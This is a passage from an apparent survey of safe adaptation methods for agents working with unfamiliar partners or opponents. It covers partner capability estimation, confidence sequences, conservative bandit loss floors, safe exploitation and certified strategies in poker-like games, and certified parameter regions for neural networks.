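Most of these methods learn how a partner behaves in one task. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn what a partner can do, because that carries over to other tasks. For example, a partner who can't carry plates when clearing the table also can't carry them when loading the dishwasher.

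Their agent represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities. After each task, it samples 500 such lists, works out how the pair would have done the task under each one, and keeps the lists whose predicted outcomes are close to what happened. It then uses these lists to decide which jobs to leave to the partner in the next task.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the agent's estimates of its partner's capabilities were almost entirely right after five tasks. At first, the simulated partner corrected about 75% of the actions the agent assigned. By the end, the rate was below 5% for a partner with few capabilities and below 30% for one with many. In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, the agent still got about two of the ten wrong after five tasks. It assigned fewer jobs its partner couldn't do, but the number of corrections hardly fell for two of the three kinds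 of partner. Overcooked offers many equally good ways to prepare a dish, and knowing what a partner can do doesn't show which way it will choose.

Human players' capabilities were harder to infer. Fifteen people each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with an assistant that did not adapt, under rules that took away some of their capabilities. Tisnikar and colleagues then tried to infer the missing capabilities from recordings of the games. Their original method compared each person's play with a single calculated plan, so it rejected correct lists of capabilities when people played differently. Depending on the rules, it got between 46% and 75% of the capabilities wrong. A revised method compared each recording with up to 50 plans for every list and reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%.

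The revised method is a large improvement over the original, but on two of the three sets of rules it did only slightly better than assuming the person could do everything. Those two sets each took away three of the ten capabilities, so that assumption would have misjudged 30% of them, while the revised method misjudged 29% and 27%. The study also doesn't show whether people would have worked better with an agent that used the estimates, because it made the estimates only after the games ended.

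### Asking instead of watching

If the partner can communicate, an agent doesn't have to infer everything from behaviour. The maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues, in which two copies of a model confused rows with columns, also show how much the first message matters. Each pair had to agree on every move through a 36-cell maze and could exchange up to 50 messages. Pairs were scored on how much of the shortest route they completed, with 1 for reaching the goal.

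When OpenAI's o3 worked with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening message, o3 typically defined its coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini's typical opening explained only what the symbols meant, and o3 partly copied that less precise style in reply.

The team then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over. This improved the results substantially, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the maze and so could not have given away the route. The longer two weak models had already been talking when o3 joined, the less it helped. The experiment used models from 2025 and involved no people, so the size of the effect may be different today. Asking works only if the partner answers truthfully.

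### How often can the agent check?

If an agent checks its evidence after every round and acts as soon as the evidence looks strong enough, each check is another chance to be misled. With an unreliable partner, the agent's belief that the partner is reliable passes 95% in the first four rounds 2.6% of the time. If the agent keeps checking, this eventually happens with 3.9% of unreliable partners.

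With two known types, the risk of mistaking an unreliable partner for a reliable one has a limit. An unreliable partner succeeds with probability 0.4, which multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 2.25, and fails with probability 0.6, which divides them by 6. The average multiplier is 0.4 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1, so the expected odds stay at their starting value of 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a nonnegative quantity of this kind has a probability of at most 1/19 of ever reaching 19. Odds of 19 correspond to a belief of 95%, so the agent becomes 95% sure that a partner is reliable for at most 5.3% of unreliable partners, however often it checks.

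An ordinary 95% confidence interval lacks this protection because its 95% chance of containing the true value applies only at one sample size chosen in advance. If an agent calculates the interval at ten evenly spaced times, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%. If the agent never stops checking, an interval is certain to miss eventually.

A *confidence sequence*, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, solves this problem. It gives an interval after every round, and there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. For a partner who does its part with a fixed but unknown probability *p*, one version works as follows. After *n* rounds with *s* successes, the agent keeps every value of *p* for which

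(*n* + 1) × (probability of exactly *s* successes in *n* rounds) > 0.05.

For the true *p*, the inverse of the left-hand side starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1 after every round. The agent would discard the true value if this inverse ever reached 20, and by Ville's result the chance of that is at most 5%.

With 90 successes in 100 rounds, this method gives a range for *p* of about 0.77 to 0.97. An ordinary interval calculated once would be narrower, about 0.82 to 0.95. For the partner who succeeded 72 times in 100, the range is 0.56 to 0.85, which excludes both the reliable and the unreliable type. The method needs no list of types, but it assumes that *p* stays the same, so the range may be wrong for a partner who changes, responds to what the agent does or only pretends to be reliable.

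Without the list, the agent also needs more rounds. With only two types to choose between, four successes in a row were enough to reach 95%. To rule out every value of *p* at which joining is no better than working alone, the agent needs 11 successes in a row, or 19 in 21 rounds. If it sees the partner's effort only when it joins, it has to risk joining in every one of those rounds.

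## How much may an agent lose while it is still learning?

If an agent can learn about its partner only by joining, it will sometimes join and fail, each time forgoing the payoff of 3 it would have earned alone. One way to limit this loss is to track the agent's total payoff and have the designer set a floor for it, such as 90% of what the safe default would have earned so far. The agent departs from the default only when the worst outcome would still leave its total at or above that floor.

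In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) worked out the theory for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's payoff. Their example is a fictional company whose manager wants to test new versions of its website. The company needs cash for daily operations, so its revenue must never fall more than 10% behind what the current version would have brought in. A limit checked only at the end of the year would not be enough, because the company might run out of money before then.

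### The ledger in the joining game

Let μ₀ be the default's payoff per round, α the share of it that the agent may give up, and *w* the worst payoff from the new action. The agent may try that action in round *t* if

(total earned in the first *t* − 1 rounds) + *w* ≥ (1 − α)μ₀*t*.

In the joining game, working alone always yields 3 and joining yields 0 at worst. If the floor is 90% of what working alone would earn, the agent may join in round *t* only if it has already earned at least 2.7*t*. It earns 27 from nine rounds alone, which is the floor for ten rounds, so it can first join in round 10. The balance in this table is the agent's total minus the floor.

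| | Total | Floor | Balance | May next join in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After nine rounds alone | 27 | 24.3 | 2.7 | round 10 |
| Round 10 fails | 27 | 27 | 0 | round 20 |
| Round 10 succeeds | 32 | 27 | 5 | round 11 |
| Round 10 succeeds, round 11 fails | 32 | 29.7 | 2.3 | round 14 |

Each round the agent works alone adds 0.3 to the balance, each success with the partner adds 2.3, and each failure subtracts 2.7. If the partner never does its part, the agent can join it only in every tenth round.

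The calculation needs no model of the partner because it relies only on two facts: working alone always yields 3, and joining never yields less than 0. But without a model, the agent has to treat every attempt to join as a likely failure, which makes it slow to try. If it could count on its partner doing its part at least 40% of the time, joining would yield at least 2 on average, and the agent could make its first attempt in round 4. However, the floor would then protect only the agent's average payoff, and only if the 40% figure was right.

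A stricter floor delays the agent's first attempt further. In this game the attempt comes in round 1/α, which is round 20 for a floor of 95% and round 100 for a floor of 99%. Even with a floor of 90%, the agent would have to work alone for 36 rounds before it could try joining four times in a row without any risk of falling below the floor.

The ledger limits the agent's losses, but the agent can't use it to judge whether joining is a good idea. With an unreliable partner, an agent that joined whenever it could would average 2.7 in the long run, because it would keep using up its whole allowance on a partner it should have given up on. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the ledger with a learning algorithm. The algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the possible loss fits within the allowance that remains.

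Wu and colleagues measure the effect of the floor by *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best action. Without a floor, a good algorithm's regret over *n* rounds grows roughly with √*n*. If each action's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed average, the floor adds a term roughly proportional to 1/(αμ₀). Halving α, the share that the agent may give up, therefore doubles the added regret, but this addition hardly grows with the number of rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

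If the payoffs can follow any pattern, the researchers' bound on the extra regret grows with 1/α² instead, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They also found that saving up for all the learning in advance multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. It is better to alternate between joining when the balance allows and rebuilding the balance when it runs low.

### When going back doesn't rebuild the balance

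In a bandit problem, every round starts from the same position. But a robot carrying one end of a cabinet halfway up the stairs can't immediately go back to earning 3 at its workbench if its partner walks off. Suppose the agent needs two rounds to get back after a failed join and earns nothing in them. The worst outcome is now three rounds of earning nothing, so the agent can't make its first attempt until round 28.

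Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the ledger to problems where an action affects the situations the agent will face later. They point out that an action can be safe in itself and still lead to a situation where the agent can't keep to its floor. Returning to the default may not help at first, because the default may do badly in a situation it would never have led to.

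Garcelon and colleagues apply the floor to the expected total payoff from the strategies the agent has used so far. Their algorithm keeps this expected total above the floor with high probability, but the agent's actual total may still fall below it. A floor on actual payoffs is generally impossible to guarantee, because even the best strategy can do badly by chance. (The joining game is an exception because working alone gives a payoff of exactly 3 every time.) A floor on each strategy's long-run average would be possible, but an agent could satisfy it and still do badly for a long time.

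Their analysis assumes that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever strategy it follows, and therefore that no mistake is permanent.

Some designers don't want early caution to offset any later losses. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a floor on the expected payoff of every episode separately. If each round of the joining game counts as an episode and the floor is 2.7, the agent no longer has to wait and can join with a probability of up to 10% in every round, including the first. However, it might join and fail in both of the first two rounds and earn nothing in either.

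### Can an agent take risks without giving anything up?

In the joining game, the designer must accept a floor below the maximin value of 3 to allow the first attempt. Game theorists have asked whether an agent could keep its full maximin value and still take advantage of a weak opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) showed in *Safe opponent exploitation* that this is possible in some games. Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the pair had earlier conjectured it was impossible.

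Their solution depends on *gifts*. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's maximin strategies. The opponent does worse because of this mistake even when the agent is playing safe, so the agent expects more than its maximin value without having taken any risk. It can risk the surplus later.

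Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. If the loser of each round pays the winner 1, the only maximin strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages 0 against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. To profit from that opponent, the agent would have to play paper more often, and it would then lose on average if the opponent switched to scissors. It has no surplus to cover that loss, so it can never safely depart from the maximin strategy.

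*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) finds a similar limit in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Compared with a best response, an agent that acts fully on its belief about the opponent gives up nothing if the belief is right and 2 if it is wrong. An agent that ignores its belief gives up 1 either way. If the agent relies partly on its belief, the loss when it is right and the loss when it is wrong add up to at least 2, so reducing one increases the other.

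In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has a fourth move that loses 3 to anything the agent plays. The agent's maximin strategy is still to play its three moves equally often. The agent starts with a balance of 0, which rises to 3 if the opponent uses the fourth move. The agent can then act on a guess, for example by playing rock because it expects scissors. If the guess is right, the balance rises to 4. If the opponent plays paper instead, the agent loses 1 and the balance falls to 2. When the balance reaches 0, the agent goes back to its maximin strategy.

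The agent may risk only what it has won in expectation. After each round, it calculates what its mixture of moves earns on average against the opponent's actual move, regardless of which of its own moves it happened to play. It then subtracts the maximin value from this average and adds the result to its balance.

To see why, suppose that an agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors counts its actual winnings. It plays safe in the first round and wins 1 a third of the time, whatever the opponent does. When it wins, it risks the 1 by playing rock in the second round, and an opponent who plays paper takes it back. When it draws or loses, it plays safe again and averages 0 in that round. Over the two rounds it averages −1/3, below its maximin value of 0, because it has gambled away the lucky wins that would have made up for its unlucky losses.

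Two earlier methods let an agent depart from its safe strategy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but their guarantees are weaker. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling used a similar ledger but added a small allowance in every round, such as 1/*t* in round *t*, which totals about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The average allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent is safe in the long run, but it can fall below its maximin value over any finite number of rounds.

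In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011), Wang, Boularias and colleagues instead identified a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's, and had the agent choose a strategy that is safe against all of them. They also tried this with a robot that plays table tennis against people. Before the person served, the robot prepared for a forehand, a backhand or a ball in the middle, and it returned more serves once it had learned the person's preferences. The safety guarantee holds only with high probability, and evidence from past rounds can't protect the agent if its opponent has just changed strategy.

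Counting gifts is harder in large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to calculate an exact maximin strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst case of whatever strategy the agent started with. Their algorithm also requires the opponent's cards to be revealed at the end of each hand, because the same bet can be a mistake with one hand and correct with another. Before each departure, the agent has to calculate how much its new strategy could lose. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) develops this check further.

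In the joining game, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays safe never earns a surplus, because working alone earns it 3 whether or not its partner does its part. If the designer set the floor at the full maximin value, the agent would never join, even if it saw its partner succeed 1,000 times. Someone has to accept a possible loss before the two can work together.

### A budget that is never refilled

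A ledger based on past profits can be a poor guide when the opponent changes. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the agent departs from a fixed reference strategy over a whole session. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Changing an even choice between two actions to 60–40 gives a divergence of about 0.02. The agent starts the session with a budget of perhaps 0.04 and subtracts the divergence of every departure from it. Winning never refills the budget, and once it is used up, the agent plays the reference strategy.

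At each decision, the agent considers several mixtures of the reference strategy and a strategy fitted to the opponent. One model estimates the risk that a mixture will lose more than a set amount at this decision. Another estimates how much future gain the agent would give up by spending part of its budget now. The agent rules out mixtures that are too risky, then chooses the one with the largest expected gain after subtracting the future gain it would give up. It also compares the opponent's recent actions with the opponent's longer record. If they differ too much, the agent returns to the reference strategy but doesn't get any budget back.

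Hu and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a form of poker small enough to analyse exactly. These results are relative to the reference strategy:

| | Average gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple best response to the estimated opponent | +0.110 | −0.185 |
| OX-Search, an earlier safe method | +0.059 | −0.030 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker without the session budget | +0.078 | −0.051 |
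| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 |

The session budget cut the worst loss by three quarters and the gain by less than a tenth. After an opponent changed, the full method needed about 9 hands to start doing consistently better than the reference strategy again, compared with about 25 without the check for changes. When opponents first encouraged the agent to adapt and then switched, the full method needed about 12 hands and OX-Search needed about 22.

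In another test, the best opportunities came late in the session. The full method still had enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that did not account for how using budget now leaves less for later.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the most an agent can win or lose in a session is *U*, a budget of *B* keeps its expected result within *U*√(2*B*) of the reference strategy's. With a budget of 0.04 and stakes of 100, the agent's expected result could be up to about 28 worse than the reference strategy's. The measured losses were smaller partly because the risk model rejected dangerous departures. Hu and colleagues warn that their checks may be less reliable with kinds of opponents they didn't prepare for.

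The opponents in these games were programs. The researchers used recordings of human players only to test how well the method predicted people's actions. Its predictions were right 52% of the time for players it hadn't seen before, compared with 45% for predictions based on a simple count of past actions. The researchers didn't compare the method with Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms. In a separate check with a trained version, adaptation changed the result in only 2 of 96 groups of games, so it is unclear how often the method makes a practical difference.

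### What can a ledger cover?

A ledger of losses works only if the losses can be added together and recovered later. Money usually meets both conditions, and time often does too, since a robot that wastes 20 seconds on a bad handover can make up the time on the next few. The stakes of each round also matter, because a partner who cooperates until a high-stakes round can use up the whole balance at once.

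The ledger is unsuitable for actions that could injure someone, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was. Suppose a designer enters an injury as a payoff of −1,000 and keeps the floor at 90%. Each round the agent spends alone adds 0.3 to the balance, so after 3,343 uneventful rounds it may take an action that could injure someone. A larger penalty only postpones that round, and nothing the agent earns afterwards heals the person. Sharing a confidential draft can't be undone either, because the agent can't make its readers forget it. Designers have to rule out such actions separately and use the ledger only for the rest.

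The ledger also determines who can spend the balance, and someone else may bear the loss. The company in Wu and colleagues' example risks its own revenue. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care and investment as other uses, but these differ in who bears the loss. An investor's earlier gains can cover their own later losses. In a clinic with a floor of 90%, nine patients who receive the standard treatment build up enough balance for a tenth to receive one that may not work at all. If it fails, the total does not fall below the floor, but the tenth patient bears the whole loss.

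The same thing can happen when an agent changes partners. After 1,000 rounds alone, an agent in the joining game has a balance of 300, enough for 111 failures in a row. If each failure also wastes the partner's time, a new partner could bear the losses this balance allows, even though the earlier caution benefited someone else. The designer can prevent this by starting a new ledger for each partner, limiting how large the balance can grow, and counting the partner's losses as well as the agent's. But the agent then has to work alone for at least nine rounds whenever it gets a new partner, even a reliable one.

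## Can a new strategy be checked before it is used?

A ledger makes an agent wait until it has saved enough to cover a failure. The designer can instead set a *risk budget*, the most that any single strategy may lose compared with the safe default. Before using a strategy, the agent calculates an upper bound on its loss, called a *certificate*, and uses the strategy only if the certificate is within the budget.

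In the joining game, joining with probability *m* risks an average loss of up to 3*m* per round, so a budget of 0.3 limits *m* to 0.1, the same limit set by a floor of 2.7 on every round. With the reliable partner, the agent then gains only 0.15 per round. The limit never rises, because even after 1,000 successes in a row, the worst possible partner is one who does nothing, and the certificate for always joining is still 3.

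For each unit an agent stands to gain in this game, it risks losing two, because it can adapt only by joining more often. In games with more choices, an agent can often get most of the gain while taking only a small part of the risk.

### Trusting a model only in part

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) considers an agent with a model of an earlier version of a poker program. The agent expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way but doesn't know how it will play the rest. It can treat this as a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and may otherwise do whatever is worst for the agent. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*.

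Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and suppose the agent's model is that its opponent always plays rock. Solving the modified game gives three different strategies, depending on how far the agent trusts the model:

| *p* | Agent's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
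| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, which would lose to rock, and it plays some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. A simpler compromise is to play paper a third of the time and the safe strategy otherwise. That has the same worst loss of 0.33 but gains only 0.33, half as much.

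Johanson and colleagues prove that for any *p* above 0, the resulting strategy earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. The theorem doesn't give the exploitability for a particular *p*, so the designer has to calculate it. In the two poker examples they plot, accepting slightly lower winnings against the model makes the strategy much less exploitable.

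Their experiments show why an agent needs some protection against a wrong model. They calculated an approximate best response to each of seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, then played every response against all seven. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. The response to one very weak program beat it by 2,170. The responses to the other six programs all lost to that weak program, by between 48 and 557, while a cautious program close to equilibrium beat it by 93.

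Even a small error in the model reduced winnings substantially. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same training method had run. The response built for the first won 106 against it, but the response built for the second won only 75 against the first. The models typically came from 5 million observed hands, far more than any person would play.

### Safe compared with what?

A restricted Nash response covers the whole game, so the agent has to solve it all again whenever its model of the opponent changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* introduces a faster method, *safe exploitation search*, which recalculates only the part of the game that the players have reached. In poker, the agent uses its model to estimate which cards the opponent probably holds, then assumes perfect play for the rest of the hand. A setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how the agent weighs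 this estimate against the worst case.

Errors in the model do less harm when it is used in this narrower way. The researchers compared safe exploitation search with a version that also used the model to predict the opponent's play for the rest of the hand. With a small error in the model and a setting of 0.7, that version was about three times as exploitable and lost to its opponent on average, while safe exploitation search won.

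The theoretical limit on the new strategy's exploitability is

(exploitability of the best strategy that differs only in the recalculated parts) + 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α),

provided that the denominator is positive. Δ measures how far the agent's original strategy falls short of that best one. τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of any opponent hand and its probability with an equilibrium opponent. If the agent thinks some hand is twice as likely as it would be in equilibrium, τ is at least 1, and the limit exists only for α below 1/3. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents who depart furthest from equilibrium, and these are often the ones with the most to exploit.

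*Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu et al., 2022) describes an agent that estimates what kind of opponent it faces. A bandit algorithm uses the results so far to choose between a greedy strategy based on that estimate and a fixed conservative one. The goal is low regret over all episodes, compared with the best single strategy in hindsight, and the method doesn't limit how much each strategy could lose at worst. In the joining game, such an agent would soon stop joining a partner who kept failing, but it would risk the full 3 in every round that it joined. An agent can therefore have low regret in the long run and still use a strategy that a deceptive opponent could exploit badly.

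The methods also differ in what they compare a loss with. Exploitability is measured against the maximin value, but an exact maximin strategy is impractical to compute in large games, so even an agent that never adapts is somewhat exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes *adaptation safety*, which requires only that the new strategy be no more exploitable than the agent's existing one.

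In one example, an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its opponent always plays scissors. The agent loses an average of 1/4 per round. If it switches to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, it wins an average of 1/4 instead. Each strategy loses an average of 1/4 per round against the opponent that best exploits it, so the switch does not increase the worst-case loss. Both strategies would still fail a test that required zero exploitability.

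Ge and colleagues build this requirement into OX-Search, the method that SafeAdapt-Poker later outperformed in Leduc hold'em. For each hand the opponent might hold, OX-Search requires that a perfect opponent could win no more from that point than it could against the original strategy. Among the strategies that meet this condition, it chooses the one that helps most against the hands the opponent probably holds. In tests on two kinds of poker, its strategies were less exploitable than the original, and errors in the model made little difference to this.

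Adaptation safety stops an agent from becoming more exploitable, but it doesn't make a bad default acceptable. If a designer had chosen a default that joins its partner half the time, the agent could already lose up to 1.5 per round, and any strategy that could lose no more than that would count as safe.

### From evidence to a checked strategy

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026, combines these ideas in a method called CS-RNR, short for confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The agent begins with a strategy close to equilibrium. In Leduc hold'em, it tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds to a raise with a low card. Some of these frequencies are estimates because cards can stay hidden.

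For each frequency, the agent maintains a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the agent checks it. After 40 hands, and then at set intervals that grow longer, the agent looks for ranges that lie entirely more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in some situation, and the agent's range for this opponent is 45% to 65%. The whole range is above 40%, so the agent treats the difference as real. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly in a session against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

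Next, the agent builds a cautious model in which the opponent folds 45% of the time, the end of the range closest to equilibrium, and plays the equilibrium strategy wherever the agent has found no difference. The model usually understates the opponent's weaknesses, so the agent gives up some possible gain.

The agent then calculates a restricted response to this model, using a variant from Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that applies the probability *p* separately at each decision instead of once per hand. It can choose *p* from seven levels between 0 and 0.9.

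For each level of *p* it considers, the agent searches the entire game for the opponent strategy that would cause the new strategy the largest loss, and that loss is the certificate. If the loss exceeds the budget, the agent discards the strategy and tries a lower level. If it is within the budget, the agent may try a higher level, up to two steps at a time. After accepting a strategy, the agent must play exactly that strategy until the next check. If the evidence no longer shows any weakness, the agent returns to equilibrium.

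The guarantee follows directly from the definition of the certificate. If *v* is the value of the game to the agent, *B* the certificate and ε the budget, then against every opponent

expected payoff per hand ≥ *v* − *B* ≥ *v* − ε.

This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own in response. In practice, the agent has only an approximate value for *v*, and the designer has to add the error in that value to the possible loss. The guarantee is on expected payoff, so the agent can still lose more in a run of bad cards.

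A wrong model can't break the guarantee because the search for the worst opponent doesn't use the model. If the agent misjudges its opponent, it may choose a strategy that gains nothing or loses, but its expected loss stays within the budget. In the joining game, for example, an agent that mistakenly thinks its partner is reliable may join with a probability of 0.1 and hope to gain 0.15. If the partner never does its part, the agent's expected loss is 0.3, as the certificate allowed.

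The budget applies to each hand separately, so with a budget of 0.15 chips, the expected loss over 800 hands could reach 120 chips. A designer who wants to limit the total also needs a ledger or a session budget.

### What did the checks achieve?

The researchers tested CS-RNR in Leduc hold'em against 24 scripted opponents, with ten sessions of 800 hands each. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half departed slightly from equilibrium in many places. The table shows the average gain over the equilibrium strategy in the last fifth of each session, in chips per hand. The budget for CS-RNR was 0.15.

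| Method | Average gain | Largest possible loss of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Model-based best response in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | Not certified |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium strategy, tries exploiting a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands, and switches fully to exploiting it only when its winnings confirm the advantage. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The gate lost money overall against three opponents because it kept losing money on trials that never established whether it had an advantage.

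The fixed restricted response gained almost as much as CS-RNR and also happened to stay within the budget, which suggests that most of the advantage over the gate came from restricted responses and not from the checks. In another test, though, a fixed *p* of 0.7 led to a possible loss of 0.248, 65% over the budget. With the check, the designer doesn't have to guess in advance which value of *p* will be safe.

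Every method that had to learn about its opponents earned less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have allowed. CS-RNR made a reliable gain against only 13 of the 24 opponents.

The researchers also audited 36,000 hands in Leduc hold'em, a larger version with five card ranks, and a small form of Liar's Dice, using opponents that changed their strategies. No expected loss exceeded its certificate by more than the allowed numerical error of 0.005. The theorem predicts this, so the audit mainly checks that the program works as intended. Against an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the agent changed strategy, the agent's largest expected loss in Leduc hold'em was 0.063 chips per hand, which equaled its certificate. A version without a budget lost an average of 1.79.

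In the larger version of Leduc hold'em, the difficulty was finding enough evidence to act. Twelve opponents departed slightly from equilibrium in many places, and this is how many of them CS-RNR could confirm a weakness in:

| Hands played | Opponents with a confirmed weakness | Average gain per hand since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 of 12 | 0.000 |
| 2,400 | 1 of 12 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 4 of 12 | 0.007 |

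A best response with perfect knowledge would have gained an average of 0.38 per hand against them. The agent learns slowly because it sees only a few of an opponent's choices in each hand. It needs about 1,000 observations of a situation to confirm that an opponent does something there 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide at most a few hundred. The agent can also miss large mistakes that occur in rare situations. Three other opponents made mistakes that a best response could have exploited for at least 1.3 chips per hand, but CS-RNR gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands.

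### When the game is too large to search

The check is fast in these small games. In Leduc hold'em, it takes about 3 milliseconds, while calculating the strategy takes 6.6 seconds. But as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, the conventional way to find a strategy's worst case is to go through the full game tree, which contains every possible sequence of events. Leduc hold'em has only 288 distinct situations in which a player has to decide, while two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states.

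An approximate search would be enough if it could never underestimate the loss. Testing a strategy against many strong opponents can underestimate the loss, because an opponent nobody tried might do more damage.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, study simulated robots with continuous movements. Two agents control different parts of the same body, and one tries to move it forward while the other tries to move it backward. The first agent learns a model of its opponent that stays close to a varied group of opponents from earlier training, so that it doesn't adapt too narrowly. No complete game tree is available for these robots, so Shen and How test how exploitable the first agent becomes by training a second opponent against it as it adapts. They report low exploitability, but that result depends on how good the second opponent was at finding weaknesses.

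### Certifying a region in advance

An agent that learns continuously may change its strategy thousands of times. A designer can certify a whole region of strategies and let the agent learn inside it, instead of checking each version. In the joining game with a budget of 0.3, this region contains every joining probability from 0 to 0.1. If learning produces a joining probability of 0.4, the agent uses 0.1.

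*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers called parameters. (The method is unrelated to SafeAdapt-Poker.) The designer first labels every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then takes a network that already avoids these actions and finds a range for each parameter, such that any network whose parameters are all within their ranges also avoids them. After each learning step, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

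To certify infinitely many networks at once, the method calculates bounds on the probabilities they could give each action. Suppose a position has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If every network gives the safe actions a total probability above 3/4, each network must give at least one of them a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action a probability below 1/4. An agent that always takes its most probable action will then take a safe one. If no position has more than *M* safe actions, the test requires their total probability to exceed *M*/(*M* + 1). The test never accepts an unsafe network, but it can reject safe ones.

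Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, then learns a second layout with the holes in different places. These are the averages over ten runs after it had learned the second layout:

| Learning method | Safe crossings, first layout | Reached the goal, first layout | Reached the goal, second layout |
|---|---|---|---|
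| No restriction | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified region | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The restriction did not reduce performance in the second layout here, though performance in the second layout dropped modestly on the largest lake tested. The certificate covers only the first layout, so an agent may fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. There is also no guarantee that the region contains a network that can cross the second layout.

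If each layout stood for a different partner, the certificate would preserve what the agent had learned about being safe with the first partner, but it would not make the agent safe with the second. The method also requires a finite list of positions and at least one safe action in each. A robot close to a person may have no safe action under a rule that forbids any chance of harm.

### What carries over to human partners?

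Poker has fixed rules, so a program can list everything an opponent might do. No such list exists for a person in a kitchen or on a building site, so a certificate there, like a maximin guarantee, can miss harmful actions. If the agent uses recorded behaviour instead, the certificate applies to people who behave like those in the recordings.

Even a complete list of actions doesn't help much when the partners need each other. An agent that wants to join in every round needs a budget of 3, which is all it could earn alone, and evidence about the partner doesn't lower that figure. The agent could instead consider only partners who fit the evidence. After 90 successes in 100 rounds, the confidence sequence gives a lower limit of about 0.77 for the partner's success rate. At that rate, always joining earns an average of 3.85, more than the 3 it would earn alone, so the agent could join every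 time. But this certificate is valid only if the range of success rates is right and the partner's rate doesn't change. A wrong model could then make the agent unsafe, which is what CS-RNR was designed to prevent.

Random choices can also cause problems when an agent works with a person. Being unpredictable helps in poker, but someone carrying a cabinet needs to know whether the robot will take the other end. A robot that does so in one lift out of ten, chosen at random, may be more trouble than one that never helps.

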